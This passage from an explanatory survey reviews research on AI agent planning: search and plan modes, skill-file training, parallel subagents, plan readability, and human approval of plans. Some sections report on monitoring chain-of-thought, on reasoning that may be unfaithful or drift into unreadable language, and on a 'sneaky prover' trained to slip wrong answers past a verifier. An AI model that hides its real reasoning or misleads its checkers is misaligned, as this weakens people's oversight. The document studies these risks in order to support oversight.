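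These percentages depend on a fuzzy judgement about whether the agent's actions matched its plan. A program made that judgement, and when two people judged 100 of the runs themselves, they agreed with each other only 71% of the time. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. A departure from the plan also isn't a failure if the agent has a good reason for it. One plan in the paper was to fetch two pillows in separate trips, but the agent found both on the same armchair.

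Departures from the plan matter if they lower success, and enforcing the plan did raise it. DeepSeek's rise from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, mentioned earlier, came from using search for every task. On SWE-bench Verified, its success rate rose from 36% with the plan in its instructions to 44% with the hierarchical mode.

### How much of the gain comes from extra attempts

Search makes three or four attempts at each task, so some of its advantage could come from the extra attempts. To check this, the researchers also ran the ordinary agent three times without a plan and used the same judge as in search to pick the best attempt. The judge was a language model with no access to the correct results.

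| Method | ALFWorld, DeepSeek | ALFWorld, Qwen | SWE-bench, DeepSeek | SWE-bench, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no plan | 44.0% | 53.5% | 38.4% | 17.9% |
| One run, plan in the instructions | 48.0% | 54.0% | 36.0% | 22.3% |
| Three runs without a plan, judge picks one | 52.6% | 66.4% | 41.0% | 30.4% |
| Enforced mode, chosen by the model | 72.1% | 66.7% | 41.5% | 31.3% |
| Hierarchical for every task | 84.0% | 71.4% | 44.2% | 33.0% |
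| Search for every task | 91.8% | 79.6% | 40.0% | 29.6% |

Extra attempts explain little of DeepSeek's gain on ALFWorld. Even a judge that always recognised a successful attempt would have reached only 60.0% with the three ordinary runs. For Qwen, the same judge would have reached 75.8%, close to the 79.6% that search achieved.

On SWE-bench Verified, three ordinary runs did slightly better than search. The hierarchical mode improved on a plan in the instructions, and three ordinary runs achieved about three-fifths of that improvement with DeepSeek and about three-quarters with Qwen. The hierarchical mode makes only one attempt, but it calls the model many more times than an ordinary run does, and the experiment did not compare it with an ordinary agent that used as many tokens. The evidence that structure itself helps is therefore strong for household tasks and weak for software.

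The success of search also depends on simulated environments, which the software can reset before each attempt. An agent that sends real emails can't undo them, so it can't try three plans and keep the best one.

### Choosing a mode

The best mode depended on the executor as well as the task. Search was the best mode on ALFWorld for DeepSeek and Qwen, but it was the worst for Gemma, which did best with the hierarchical mode. Models were poor at choosing the mode that suited them. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, using the best single mode for every task beat letting the model choose. The exception was Gemma on WebArena, where it scored 43.2% with its own choices and 37.8% with the best single mode.

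The researchers tested whether the models' choices depended on the individual task by shuffling them among the tasks. If a model had chosen search for 30 tasks, it still got search for 30, but these were picked at random. Success rates hardly changed, and no difference was larger than chance would produce. The models evidently had favourite modes and did not match them to tasks.

There may have been little to gain from matching modes to tasks. An ideal chooser that always picked a successful mode, where one existed, would have raised DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld from 91.8% to 95.3%. Running search three times and counting any success gave 97.8%. Across the benchmarks, repeating the best single mode brought success rates to within three percentage points of the ideal chooser, or above it. A developer would therefore gain more by testing the modes on a sample of tasks and using the best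 one throughout than by asking the model to choose each time.

Letting the models reason before choosing a mode did not reliably help, and it lowered DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld from 72.1% to 65.6%. Showing them eight example tasks, each paired with the mode that had worked, raised the 65.6% to 81.2%, though the gains on other benchmarks were much smaller.

Plans that looked better were also not reliably more successful. A second model rated each plan from 0 to 3 without seeing how it turned out. DeepSeek's sequential plans averaged 2.84 and its search plans 2.53, yet the search plans succeeded far more often. Within each mode, ratings and success were almost unrelated.

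### Training the writer on the executor's results

Results can show what will help, even if a model's choice and the look of a plan do not. *CODESKILL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to advise another agent, based on how well that agent performed with the advice. The small model writes skill files rather than plans, but the same training could in principle apply to a planner.

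The writer, a version of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, receives records of an agent's past work. It writes new skill files, revises old ones, merges those that overlap and drops the rest. During training, the researchers gave each new file to a programming agent that ran on a larger Qwen3.5 model, whose own settings they left unchanged. The writer then received a reward:

**reward = λ × quality + use × (score with the file − average score without it)**

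Another model rated the file's quality, which is weighted by the constant λ, and estimated *use*, a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the agent had followed the file. Suppose the agent had solved a task in two out of five runs without help, for an average of 0.4. If it solves the task with the file, the difference is 0.6. If it followed only half of the advice, *use* is 0.5 and the writer gets credit for 0.3. Multiplying by *use* keeps the writer from getting much reward for a success that had little to do with its file. For each record, the training compared several outputs and made the better ones more likely.

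The researchers averaged the agent's success over four groups of programming tasks.

| Who wrote the skill files | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 29.3% |
| The small model, without training | 29.7% |
| The small model, trained only to imitate GPT-5.4-mini | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35.3% |
| The small model, trained on the agent's results as well | 40.4% |

Feedback from the executor thus made a small writer more useful than the larger model it had first imitated. The trained writer also raised the success rate from 25.9% to 36.5% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks not used in its training.

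The average is less reliable than it looks, for two reasons. First, one of the four groups contained only 43 projects, yet it counts as much toward the average as the 150 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The agent completed three of the 43 without files and eight with them. Second, the researchers built the files from the agent's runs on the test tasks. For each task, they removed any file that drew on that task, so the agent never received its own answer, but it still had advice from closely related tasks. A team without earlier runs on similar tasks can expect a smaller gain.

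The experiment also gives some evidence on whether agents need facts or the order of steps. Some files described a strategy for a whole task, while others described how to react to a particular event, such as an error message. Agents averaged 32.3% success with only the strategy files and 35.1% with only the event files. This fits the idea that strong agents lack local knowledge more than an outline, but there were also nearly three times as many event files, which may explain some of the difference.

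### Whether the writer has to suit the executor

A skill file that suits one model might not suit another. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (Huang, Du and Lan, 2026) concludes that a file's value depends heavily on the combination of the model that writes it and the model that uses it. In the study, models wrote the files from 13 software developers' earlier sessions with agents, recording preferences such as a liking for small changes. The agents then repeated other sessions with a simulated developer, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored the results out of 100.

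The table shows how many points the files added or cost. "Low", "medium", "high" and "max" are settings for how much a model reasons.

| Executor | File by GPT-5.6 Sol (low) | File by GPT-6 Astra (medium) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (low) | +2.4 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | −1.9 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (medium) | +0.2 | +1.0 |

Executors gained more from a file written by the same model on the same setting than from the other writer's file. This would fit the idea that models write best for themselves, but differences this small could easily be noise. Without any file, Sol on its high setting scored 68.6 in one half of the experiment and 63.1 in the other, a gap larger than any effect in the table.

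Only one of the eight results, the 1.8 points for Sol on its maximum setting, was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and Huang and colleagues don't mention correcting for the eight comparisons. If the files had no effect, eight independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about a third of the time. The experiment is therefore compatible with a pairing effect but is not good evidence for one.

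Matching the file to the developer also made little difference. With Sol on its low setting as both writer and executor, agents scored 67.6 with a file about the right developer and 67.8 with a file about a different one. They scored 68.4 with a general file drawn from all the developers and 65.3 with no file. The files may have helped mostly by giving advice that suits any developer.

CODESKILL provides evidence against a strong pairing effect. Its writer trained only on a Qwen agent's results, yet it also raised a GPT-5.4-mini agent's average success rate from 21.8% to 31.6%. But on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better with files it had written itself (56.7% against 56.0%).

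### Parallel subagents

An agent that has divided a task can give the parts to *subagents*, which are separate runs of a model, each with its own context window. Several subagents can work at the same time, and each has to process only the material for its own part.

The earlier formula shows how many tokens this can save. In the attendance example, an agent that read 40 records one at a time processed 820,000 tokens. If four subagents read ten records each, each processes 55,000 tokens, for a total of 220,000. Each subagent also has to read instructions and write a report, but these add few tokens when the records are long.

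In June 2025, two companies published opposite advice about subagents within days of each other. Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent plans a search, sends out several subagents to research different aspects at once, and combines their reports. On the company's own research test, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. But systems with several agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. The attendance example suggests that dividing the reading need not cause such an increase, so the wider search probably accounts for much of it. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from dividing the task and how much from doing more work.

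Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, argued against dividing a task among agents in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Its example is a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One subagent builds a background in the style of Super Mario, while another builds a bird that neither looks nor moves like the one in the game. Both make reasonable choices about what the instructions left open, but the choices don't match. Cognition concluded that every action contains unstated decisions, so an agent needs the full record of earlier work, not just a summary of its task. It recommended a single agent that does the steps in order, with a separate model to condense the record when it gets too long.

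The two companies were mostly describing different work. Subagents that look up the directors of different companies rarely need to know what the others have found, while programmers who write parts of the same game constantly depend on one another's decisions. Anthropic itself noted that most programming tasks have fewer parts that can truly be done in parallel than research does. Yang and colleagues describe the same weakness in parallel reasoning generally, where separate lines of work can reach incompatible conclusions that are hard to combine.

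### Parallel and sequential tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) addressed the dispute with a controlled experiment that compared a single agent with four ways of organising several agents, in 180 combinations of model, task and organisation. Every setup had the same tools and similar token limits, which removes the main doubt about Anthropic's figures.

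On financial analysis, where agents can examine different sources separately, a group with a central coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, where each item an agent makes changes what it can make next, every form of group scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. The agents used part of their limited tokens on messages to one another, and they had no work they could do in parallel.

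Coordination also affected how mistakes spread. By the researchers' measure, agents that worked independently, with nobody checking their results, amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent. A central coordinator reduced this to 4.4 times. Groups also brought little or no benefit once a single agent could do about 45% of a task set. As models improve, fewer tasks may therefore justify a group, although a group can still finish parallel work sooner.

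The study used only four sets of tasks, so it can't separate the effect of parallel structure from the other differences between finance and Minecraft. Its results are still consistent with the simple account of the tradeoff. Using subagents requires handovers, and each one can lose information. On a parallel task, a few handovers save time and context, but on a sequential task they save nothing.

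Developers can't assume that a model will delegate well by default. In its guide to GPT-6, OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra "may delegate less often than desired for your workflow". It suggests instructing the model to delegate whenever parallel work could save time or improve quality, and says the model responds well to guidance on when and how to delegate. The guide gives no figures for how often Astra delegates or how much is lost when it doesn't. The instruction will probably be useful for comparing 50 suppliers, but the default may work better for repairing one tangled program.

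## What it costs to keep a machine's plan readable

A model that divides a task to suit itself may produce a plan that nobody else can follow. A person who has to approve the plan, correct it or take over halfway needs a *readable plan*, one they can follow and check with reasonable effort. They also need the plan to be *faithful*, meaning that the system does what the plan describes. A plan can be readable even though the system does the work quite differently, or faithful but too tangled to read.

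### Weighing cost against surprise

Robot researchers had a formula for this trade-off before language-model agents existed. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to darken a bright room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot can't move around easily, breaking the bulbs may take the least effort, but no one in the room would expect it. Their planner therefore looks for the plan with the lowest total of

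**cost of the plan + α × distance from the plan the observer expects**

The weight α sets how much efficiency the designer will give up to avoid a surprise. In an invented example, a hospital robot takes medicine from the pharmacy to a ward, and the nurses expect it to use the main corridor. The distance is the number of unexpected corridors on its route, so the robot may take up to α extra minutes to avoid each one.

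| Route | Minutes | Unexpected corridors | Total, α = 0 | Total, α = 1 | Total, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basement | 10 | 6 | **10** | 16 | 28 |
| Partly basement | 12 | 2 | 12 | **14** | 18 |
| Main corridor | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 | **16** |

The robot takes the basement if α is below 0.5, the mixed route if α is between 0.5 and 2, and the main corridor if α is higher. Switching from the basement to the mixed route adds two minutes and avoids four surprises, or half a minute per surprise. A designer who insists on a fully expected route must also avoid the last two surprises, which adds another four minutes, or two minutes per surprise.

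The distance also depends on the observer. If somebody tells the nurses about the basement, they will expect the robot to go that way, and the fastest route becomes readable without any change to the robot's plan. But explanations take up people's attention, and sometimes the robot has no way to give one.

Researchers use several words for behaviour that is easy to follow. A plan is *explicable* if it is close to what the observer expects. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning around people, measures this by the plan's distance from the nearest plan the observer would expect. A plan is *predictable* if the observer can tell from the steps so far what comes next. In their work on robot motion, Dragan and Srinivasa call behaviour *legible* if it reveals the goal to somebody who doesn't know it. Suppose a robot arm reaches for the left of two cups. A straight movement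 is predictable to a person who knows which cup it is reaching for. A movement that first swings out to the left is more legible, because it rules out the other cup early.

Researchers don't use these words consistently. For example, Zhang and colleagues compare their "predictability" to Dragan's legibility, and researchers who study language models often call any easy-to-read text "legible".

### What two robots paid

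*Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) measured what is lost by keeping a machine's plan readable in two settings. In the first, 20 licensed drivers watched a simulated self-driving car and marked each of its actions as expected or not. The researchers trained a program to predict these judgements, and a planner used the predictions to search for more explicable plans.

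On all 13 new problems, people rated the explicable plans as more explicable than the lowest-cost plans. The explicable plan cost more in seven problems and the same in the other six. Reordering a plan's actions can make it clearer without raising its cost. For example, a car that signals before it changes lanes takes the same actions as one that signals afterwards, but only the first makes sense to other drivers. The planner had a high cost limit so that it would find the most explicable plans. A compromise might have cost less in some of the seven problems.

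In the second setting, a robot delivered drinks, parcels and electronic devices in an office. All eight explicable plans had higher costs than the lowest-cost plans, mainly because the robot made separate trips for drinks and devices. People had a good reason to expect separate trips, which kept drinks from spilling on the devices, but the robot's cost measure apparently left out this risk. It is therefore hard to isolate how much of the added cost came from making the plans readable.

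Observers don't always agree on what to expect, either. When Kulkarni and colleagues asked the 20 drivers whether the car should signal as soon as it starts to drift from the centre of its lane, 11 said no, so no single plan could have matched all their expectations.

These robots' plans were faithful by design, because the robots carried out the same list of actions the planner had written. Language models' stated plans and explanations aren't guaranteed to be faithful. As earlier sections described, a model may say it added two numbers by a method it didn't use, and agents often depart from the plans they declare.

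### Rewards for readable reasoning

Current models learn to reason largely through *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that makes rewarded outputs more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model isn't rewarded for keeping its reasoning clear.

In an early attempt to change this, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained three kinds of model against one another in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A small *verifier* learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A *helpful prover* was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a *sneaky prover* was rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. During training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate.

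People with limited time then checked solutions from different stages of training. They judged the helpful prover's later solutions more accurately than its earlier ones, but the sneaky prover's later solutions less accurately. Training a model to satisfy a small verifier can therefore make its work easier for people to check, but only if the reward also requires the work to be correct. A model rewarded only for correct answers might improve more than the helpful prover did, so the helpful prover's progress doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy from training for clarity.

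The Chinese company DeepSeek measured more directly how keeping reasoning readable affects performance. One of its models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made the text hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fixing this with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters both with and without this reward. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training continued. The reward kept the model to one language, and the model did about as well in mathematics but slightly worse in programming.

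*Think Natively* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for a model with 1.5 billion parameters that was meant to reason in the user's language. When the researchers removed the reward for doing so, the model's accuracy rose, but it answered every question in English.

Both experiments measure what a model loses by staying in a particular language, which is only one part of readability. Bilingual readers, who often mix languages themselves, may have no trouble with mixed text. The results give little idea of what a model would lose by having to state its assumptions or put its steps in a sensible order.

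### Does training make reasoning harder to read?

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers lets a model's language drift away from people's, and that limiting the drift also limits performance. A mild example is a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. In more extreme cases, models have written reasoning that looks like nonsense to people. Sullivan and Koller cite Jose, who found that removing such passages made models perform considerably worse.

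Sullivan and Koller define drift as a distance between two probability distributions. For each prompt, they compare how likely people and the model are to write a particular text, meaning the reasoning together with the answer:

**drift = the average, over texts people write, of ln(probability that a person writes it / probability that the model writes it)**

The drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do. It is large if the model hardly ever produces texts that people often write. The paper proves three results about it:

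- **Training on examples:** The drift has a fixed upper limit, because the model is learning to imitate a fixed collection of texts.
- **Training on correct answers:** The drift has no upper limit, because the reward does not depend on the reasoning.
- **Limiting the drift:** Whatever limit a developer sets, a model with a higher limit could earn a higher average reward.

The definition of drift in the last result covers more than readability, so the result doesn't prove that keeping plans readable always lowers performance. Suppose people write solutions to a problem in plain English, and half are right. A model writes the same way, except that 90% of its solutions are right. Its drift is ½ ln(0.5/0.9) + ½ ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. At 99% right the drift is 1.61, and at 99.9% it is 2.76. Drift grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero, even though a person could have written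 every solution.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model writes people's mistaken reasoning and then gives the right answer, the reasoning no longer means what it used to. That would make the text unfaithful but still readable, and the model in this example avoids the problem by writing correct reasoning. They also say they have not established how much drift a given performance gain requires in practice. The proof therefore doesn't show whether a developer would have to give up a lot of performance for readable reasoning or almost none.

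In their experiments, drift arose when a model had to learn a task that its earlier training had not prepared it for. Separate training runs also developed different language habits, even with the same starting model and the same data. A person or program that has learned to follow one model's reasoning may therefore have trouble following another's.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make reasoning worse. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that small puzzle-solving models reasoned better during this training, mainly because they considered more possible moves. The study measured the quality of the search but not whether a person could read it.

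The best evidence that strong models can stay readable comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade the reasoning of five models, including itself, on difficult questions from mathematics, science and visual puzzles. *Legibility* measured whether the user could follow the reasoning, and *coverage* measured whether the text contained every step the user would need to reach the same answer. Both grades ran from 0 to 4, and the table gives the averages as percentages.

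| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

To check the grader, the researchers damaged some of the texts, for example by rewriting them in an invented language or removing an important step. The grades fell as they should. In case Gemini 2.5 Pro graded its own reasoning more leniently, they repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader and got similar results.

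These high scores don't rule out the drift that Sullivan and Koller describe. Emmons and colleagues graded only correct answers to benchmark questions, and all five models date from 2025. A newer model that works on a task for hours may write differently. The grader also took no points off for length or wrong turns, so a text with a perfect score might still take a person an hour to read.

### Reasoning that a weaker model can use

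A person who takes over a half-finished plan needs more than clear sentences. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether weaker models could continue the reasoning of stronger ones. They collected 84,396 reasoning texts from 12 openly available models on mathematics, science and law-school entrance questions. They gave two small models increasingly long opening sections of each text and asked them to finish the problem. A text scored higher the more often the small models found the right answer, averaged over all the lengths.

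GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, but its reasoning ranked 11th for usefulness to the small models. Yet it scored 99.7% for legibility in the DeepMind test. So a text can be easy to follow sentence by sentence and still skip steps that a weaker reader needs.

Roytburg and colleagues report a weak negative correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and the usefulness of its reasoning across all the models and tests. The evidence for a general trade-off is weaker than that, because the paper's overall ranks for the 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.17, which could easily be chance. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the third-highest accuracy and the most useful reasoning, so a strong model can still produce reasoning that weaker models can use.

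Brevity was more clearly tied to lower usefulness. Gemma-3-12B wrote 686 tokens per problem on average and ranked seventh for usefulness, while OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 tokens and ranked second. Three other models with useful reasoning also wrote at length and often repeated themselves or changed approach. The details that help a weak model continue may therefore make the text slower for a person to read.

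### Readable text that may not be the reasoning

None of these scores show whether a model's reasoning is faithful. Emmons and colleagues explain that nobody can measure this directly because nobody can fully interpret what happens inside a model. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that rewarding correct answers encourages reasoning that helps produce them but does not require that reasoning to be a valid derivation.

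There is more reason to trust a model's written steps on difficult tasks, because the model needs them to find the answer. On an easy problem, it may find the answer first and then add an explanation that played no part in finding it. Emmons and colleagues chose difficult questions for this reason. But even steps that the model needs may leave out some of what influenced its answer.

Users of commercial models often can't read the original reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues excluded GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash from their study because the providers release only summaries of the models' reasoning. A summary can be much easier to read than the original, but the reader has to trust that it leaves out nothing important.

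The same problem can arise when agents write to one another. In its guide to GPT-6, OpenAI warns that messages between agents may contain grammar or spacing errors. It suggests telling the model that its messages "may be read by a human, so ensure they are legible", and to always put spaces between words and numbers. The guide doesn't report how common the errors are or whether the instruction affects performance. Correcting a missing space should take very little effort, far less than changing how the agents divide the work.

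This instruction has an advantage over translating the messages afterwards, because the person reads the same text that the other agent acts on. Some users have built tools that rewrite Claude's messages in plain English. If such a tool gets a message wrong, the person may approve something the agents never agreed to do.

### A strong chess engine with a weak partner

In chess, researchers can measure how much playing strength a program gives up to suit a weaker partner. People who copy a strong engine's move often can't continue the plan behind it. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built engines meant to leave a weaker partner positions they can handle.

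They tested them in a form of team chess. Each side had a strong engine and a weak one, and before every move a coin toss decided which of the two would play it. The weak partner was always Maia, a program that imitates human players, set to the level of someone who plays better than about 20% of users on a chess website. The opposing team paired another copy of Maia with Leela, an engine of superhuman strength. The researchers built three alternatives to Leela:

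- **Tree** searches ahead using only Maia's judgement of moves and positions.
- **Expector** considers who might play the next two moves and picks the move with the best average result.
- **Attuned** is a version of Leela with further training on 10,000 games between mixed teams.

The table shows the share of points each engine won, with a draw counting as half a win. Each team result is based on 1,000 to 10,000 games.

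| Engine | With Maia, against Leela and Maia | Alone, against Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 0.0% |

All three engines lost badly to Leela when they played alone, but beat it when both sides had a weak partner. The second Maia did badly in both settings, so being weak and similar to the partner is not enough. The three engines also won between 55% and 60% of their games in a variant where the strong engine names a type of piece and the weak one chooses the move.

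Hamade and colleagues calculated how much each move lowered a team's chance of winning. On average, Expector's moves lowered it by 0.21 percentage points more than Leela's did, but its partner's moves lowered it by 0.84 points less than those of Leela's partner, so the team gained overall. Part of this gain came from setting traps for the weak opponent rather than from being easy to follow. A version of Expector designed only to help its own partner still won 57.0% of its games.

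The engines needed a fairly accurate model of their partner. A version of Expector that used only a general model of players at a similar level won a median of 53.3% when partnered with models of 23 individual players. It won 44.0% when partnered with Stockfish, a conventional engine that had been weakened to match Maia's strength. A plan that suits one weak partner can therefore work badly with another of equal skill. All the partners were programs, and the researchers leave tests with human players to future work.

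### Teaching a machine's plans to grandmasters

The alternative is to leave the machine's plans as they are and teach people to follow them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). They looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the line of play it chose from those it rejected. Each pattern was a possible chess concept, an idea that could guide a plan of several moves.

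The researchers then kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than they fitted games between people. In one position, the natural move for White is to continue attacking Black's king, but AlphaZero moves its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

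| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since four people are a very small sample. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have just learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied other AlphaZero games could have tested the second explanation. Even if the lesson worked as intended, less skilled players might not have learned from it.

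Teaching people AlphaZero's concepts does not weaken its play, but it takes up experts' time. The grandmasters could rely on the moves they studied because these came directly from AlphaZero's search. The descriptions of the concepts are less certain, because the researchers wrote them afterwards and warn that they may not capture the full idea.

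## How people and agents share and check a plan

A readable plan prevents mistakes only if someone reads it while they can still change something. People who work with agents may approve a plan before the work starts, edit it with the agent, check progress at set points, or judge only the result. Experiments show that people improve some plans and make others worse, and that they often miss errors in what they approve.

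### Who can see and change what

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a fixed sequence for approving plans. A subagent explores the project with tools that can read files but not change them, and prepares a plan. The main agent shows the plan to the user, who approves it or sends it back with comments. The agent changes files only after the user approves the plan. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that the software company Zup added a similar stage to its programming agent because developers wanted to check the strategy before the agent carried out complex or risky tasks.

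In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it before approving it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that approving a plan does not authorize every method of carrying it out. When approving, the user also chooses how closely to supervise the rest of the work. One option is to review every edit, and another is to leave this to an automated check.

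In joint editing, both the person and the agent can change the plan, even after work has begun. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system that supports joint editing for tasks on the web and with files. The agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then shows its plan as a list of plain sentences. The user edits the list or asks for changes, and the agent starts when the user accepts the plan. The user can watch the agent's browser, pause the work and take over the mouse. If the agent needs a new plan halfway through, the user has to accept that too. A plan written as a Python program would have been more flexible, but the researchers chose sentences because users find them easier to understand.

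With checks at set points, the person sees one proposed action and allows or refuses it. Magentic-UI always asks before an irreversible action, such as uploading a file, and never asks before scrolling. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a more general rule: the agent should stop if its chance of success looks too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a set budget.

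A person who judges only the result receives a finished file or code change and accepts it, rejects it or asks for corrections. This seems to be common in programming. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 agent-written code changes that projects had accepted, and 79.1% showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for changes or made any. The reviewers may still have read them carefully, because an approval doesn't record how carefully someone read the change. At a financial technology company described in *Who Approved This?* (2026), one recorded approval could represent an agent's reading of the code, an engineer's check of the agent's findings and the engineer's decision.

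### When people made the plan worse

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured how people's involvement affects the result. An agent built on GPT-3.5 planned six everyday tasks and carried them out in a simulation. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was correct and three for which it was flawed. They divided 248 online participants into four groups: one could edit the plan, one could correct each action during execution, one could do both and one could do neither. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

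| Task | Neither | Execution only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set and change alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Across all six tasks, the groups did not differ significantly, because involvement helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The plan for the currency task put two required transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always left one out unless the user split the step. Few users did, although a tutorial had explained the rule. The plan for the alarm task was already correct, and some users made it worse. The plan for the trip was also correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and only users who could step in during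 execution could correct this.

Editing lowered the average quality of all three correct plans and of one flawed plan. It raised success on the currency task by about 12 percentage points and lowered it on the alarm task by about 14. If these two tasks were typical, letting people edit would raise overall success only if more than half of an agent's plans were flawed. People who could edit the plan also reported more mental demand and less confidence in the plan.

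Participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. The results imply that people who could not edit the plans trusted 87% of the flawed ones and 87% of the correct ones. This trust was badly misplaced for low-quality plans, which led to a correct result in only 1.8% of cases across the study, compared with 59% for medium-quality plans and 66.7% for high-quality ones. Even a correct plan did not guarantee success, since the agent succeeded in only 6% of its attempts at the trip when nobody stepped in.

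A current agent would probably carry out both currency transactions from a single step. Some participants may have spoiled plans only because they broke an unfamiliar formatting rule. Participants also had little at stake, since the bonus was five pence for each good plan or correct result. The study is therefore better evidence that people overlook flaws in a plausible plan than that editing plans harms the work of agents in 2026.

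### What people add to a plan

Participants in a small study of Magentic-UI mostly edited plans for a different reason. Seven of the 12 changed plans to add their own preferences. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a laptop charger. An agent might reasonably plan to look for it on Amazon, but the user may know that only the manufacturer sells the official one. Being better at ordering steps would not give the agent that fact. Participants found it easy to say what they wanted changed, though some complained that the agent ignored changes they made later.

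The researchers also tested the system with simulated users, on 162 questions that require web searches, files or calculations. The agent alone answered 30.3% correctly. With a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question, it answered 51.9% correctly. The agent asked this user for help in only 10% of the tasks, but the user also gave the final answer in 18% of the tasks, whenever the agent had none, and sometimes revealed the answer by accident. The experiment combined advice on the plan, help during the work and answers at the end, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the plan.

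*Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) lets users assign each step of a plan to themselves or to the agent. The system works inside a document editor for scientists and runs like a computational notebook, where the user can carry out one step, correct the result and then continue. In a laboratory study, 16 researchers used Cocoa for one task and a chat interface with the same agent for another. They edited 28 of the 86 steps in their plans, reassigned 15, added 12 and deleted 4.

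The participants found Cocoa easier to steer than the chat interface, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3, but not significantly easier to use or more useful. Several ran the plan one step at a time so they could remove irrelevant papers before the agent used them in a summary. The chat interface offered neither an editable plan nor editable results, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two made steering easier. It also relied on the participants' ratings, and nobody measured whether their research improved.

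Most participants in the lab study gave every step to the agent, partly to see what it could do. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, such as reading papers closely and deciding what was new about an idea. So a short test may overstate how much people want to delegate.

### Approval without much checking

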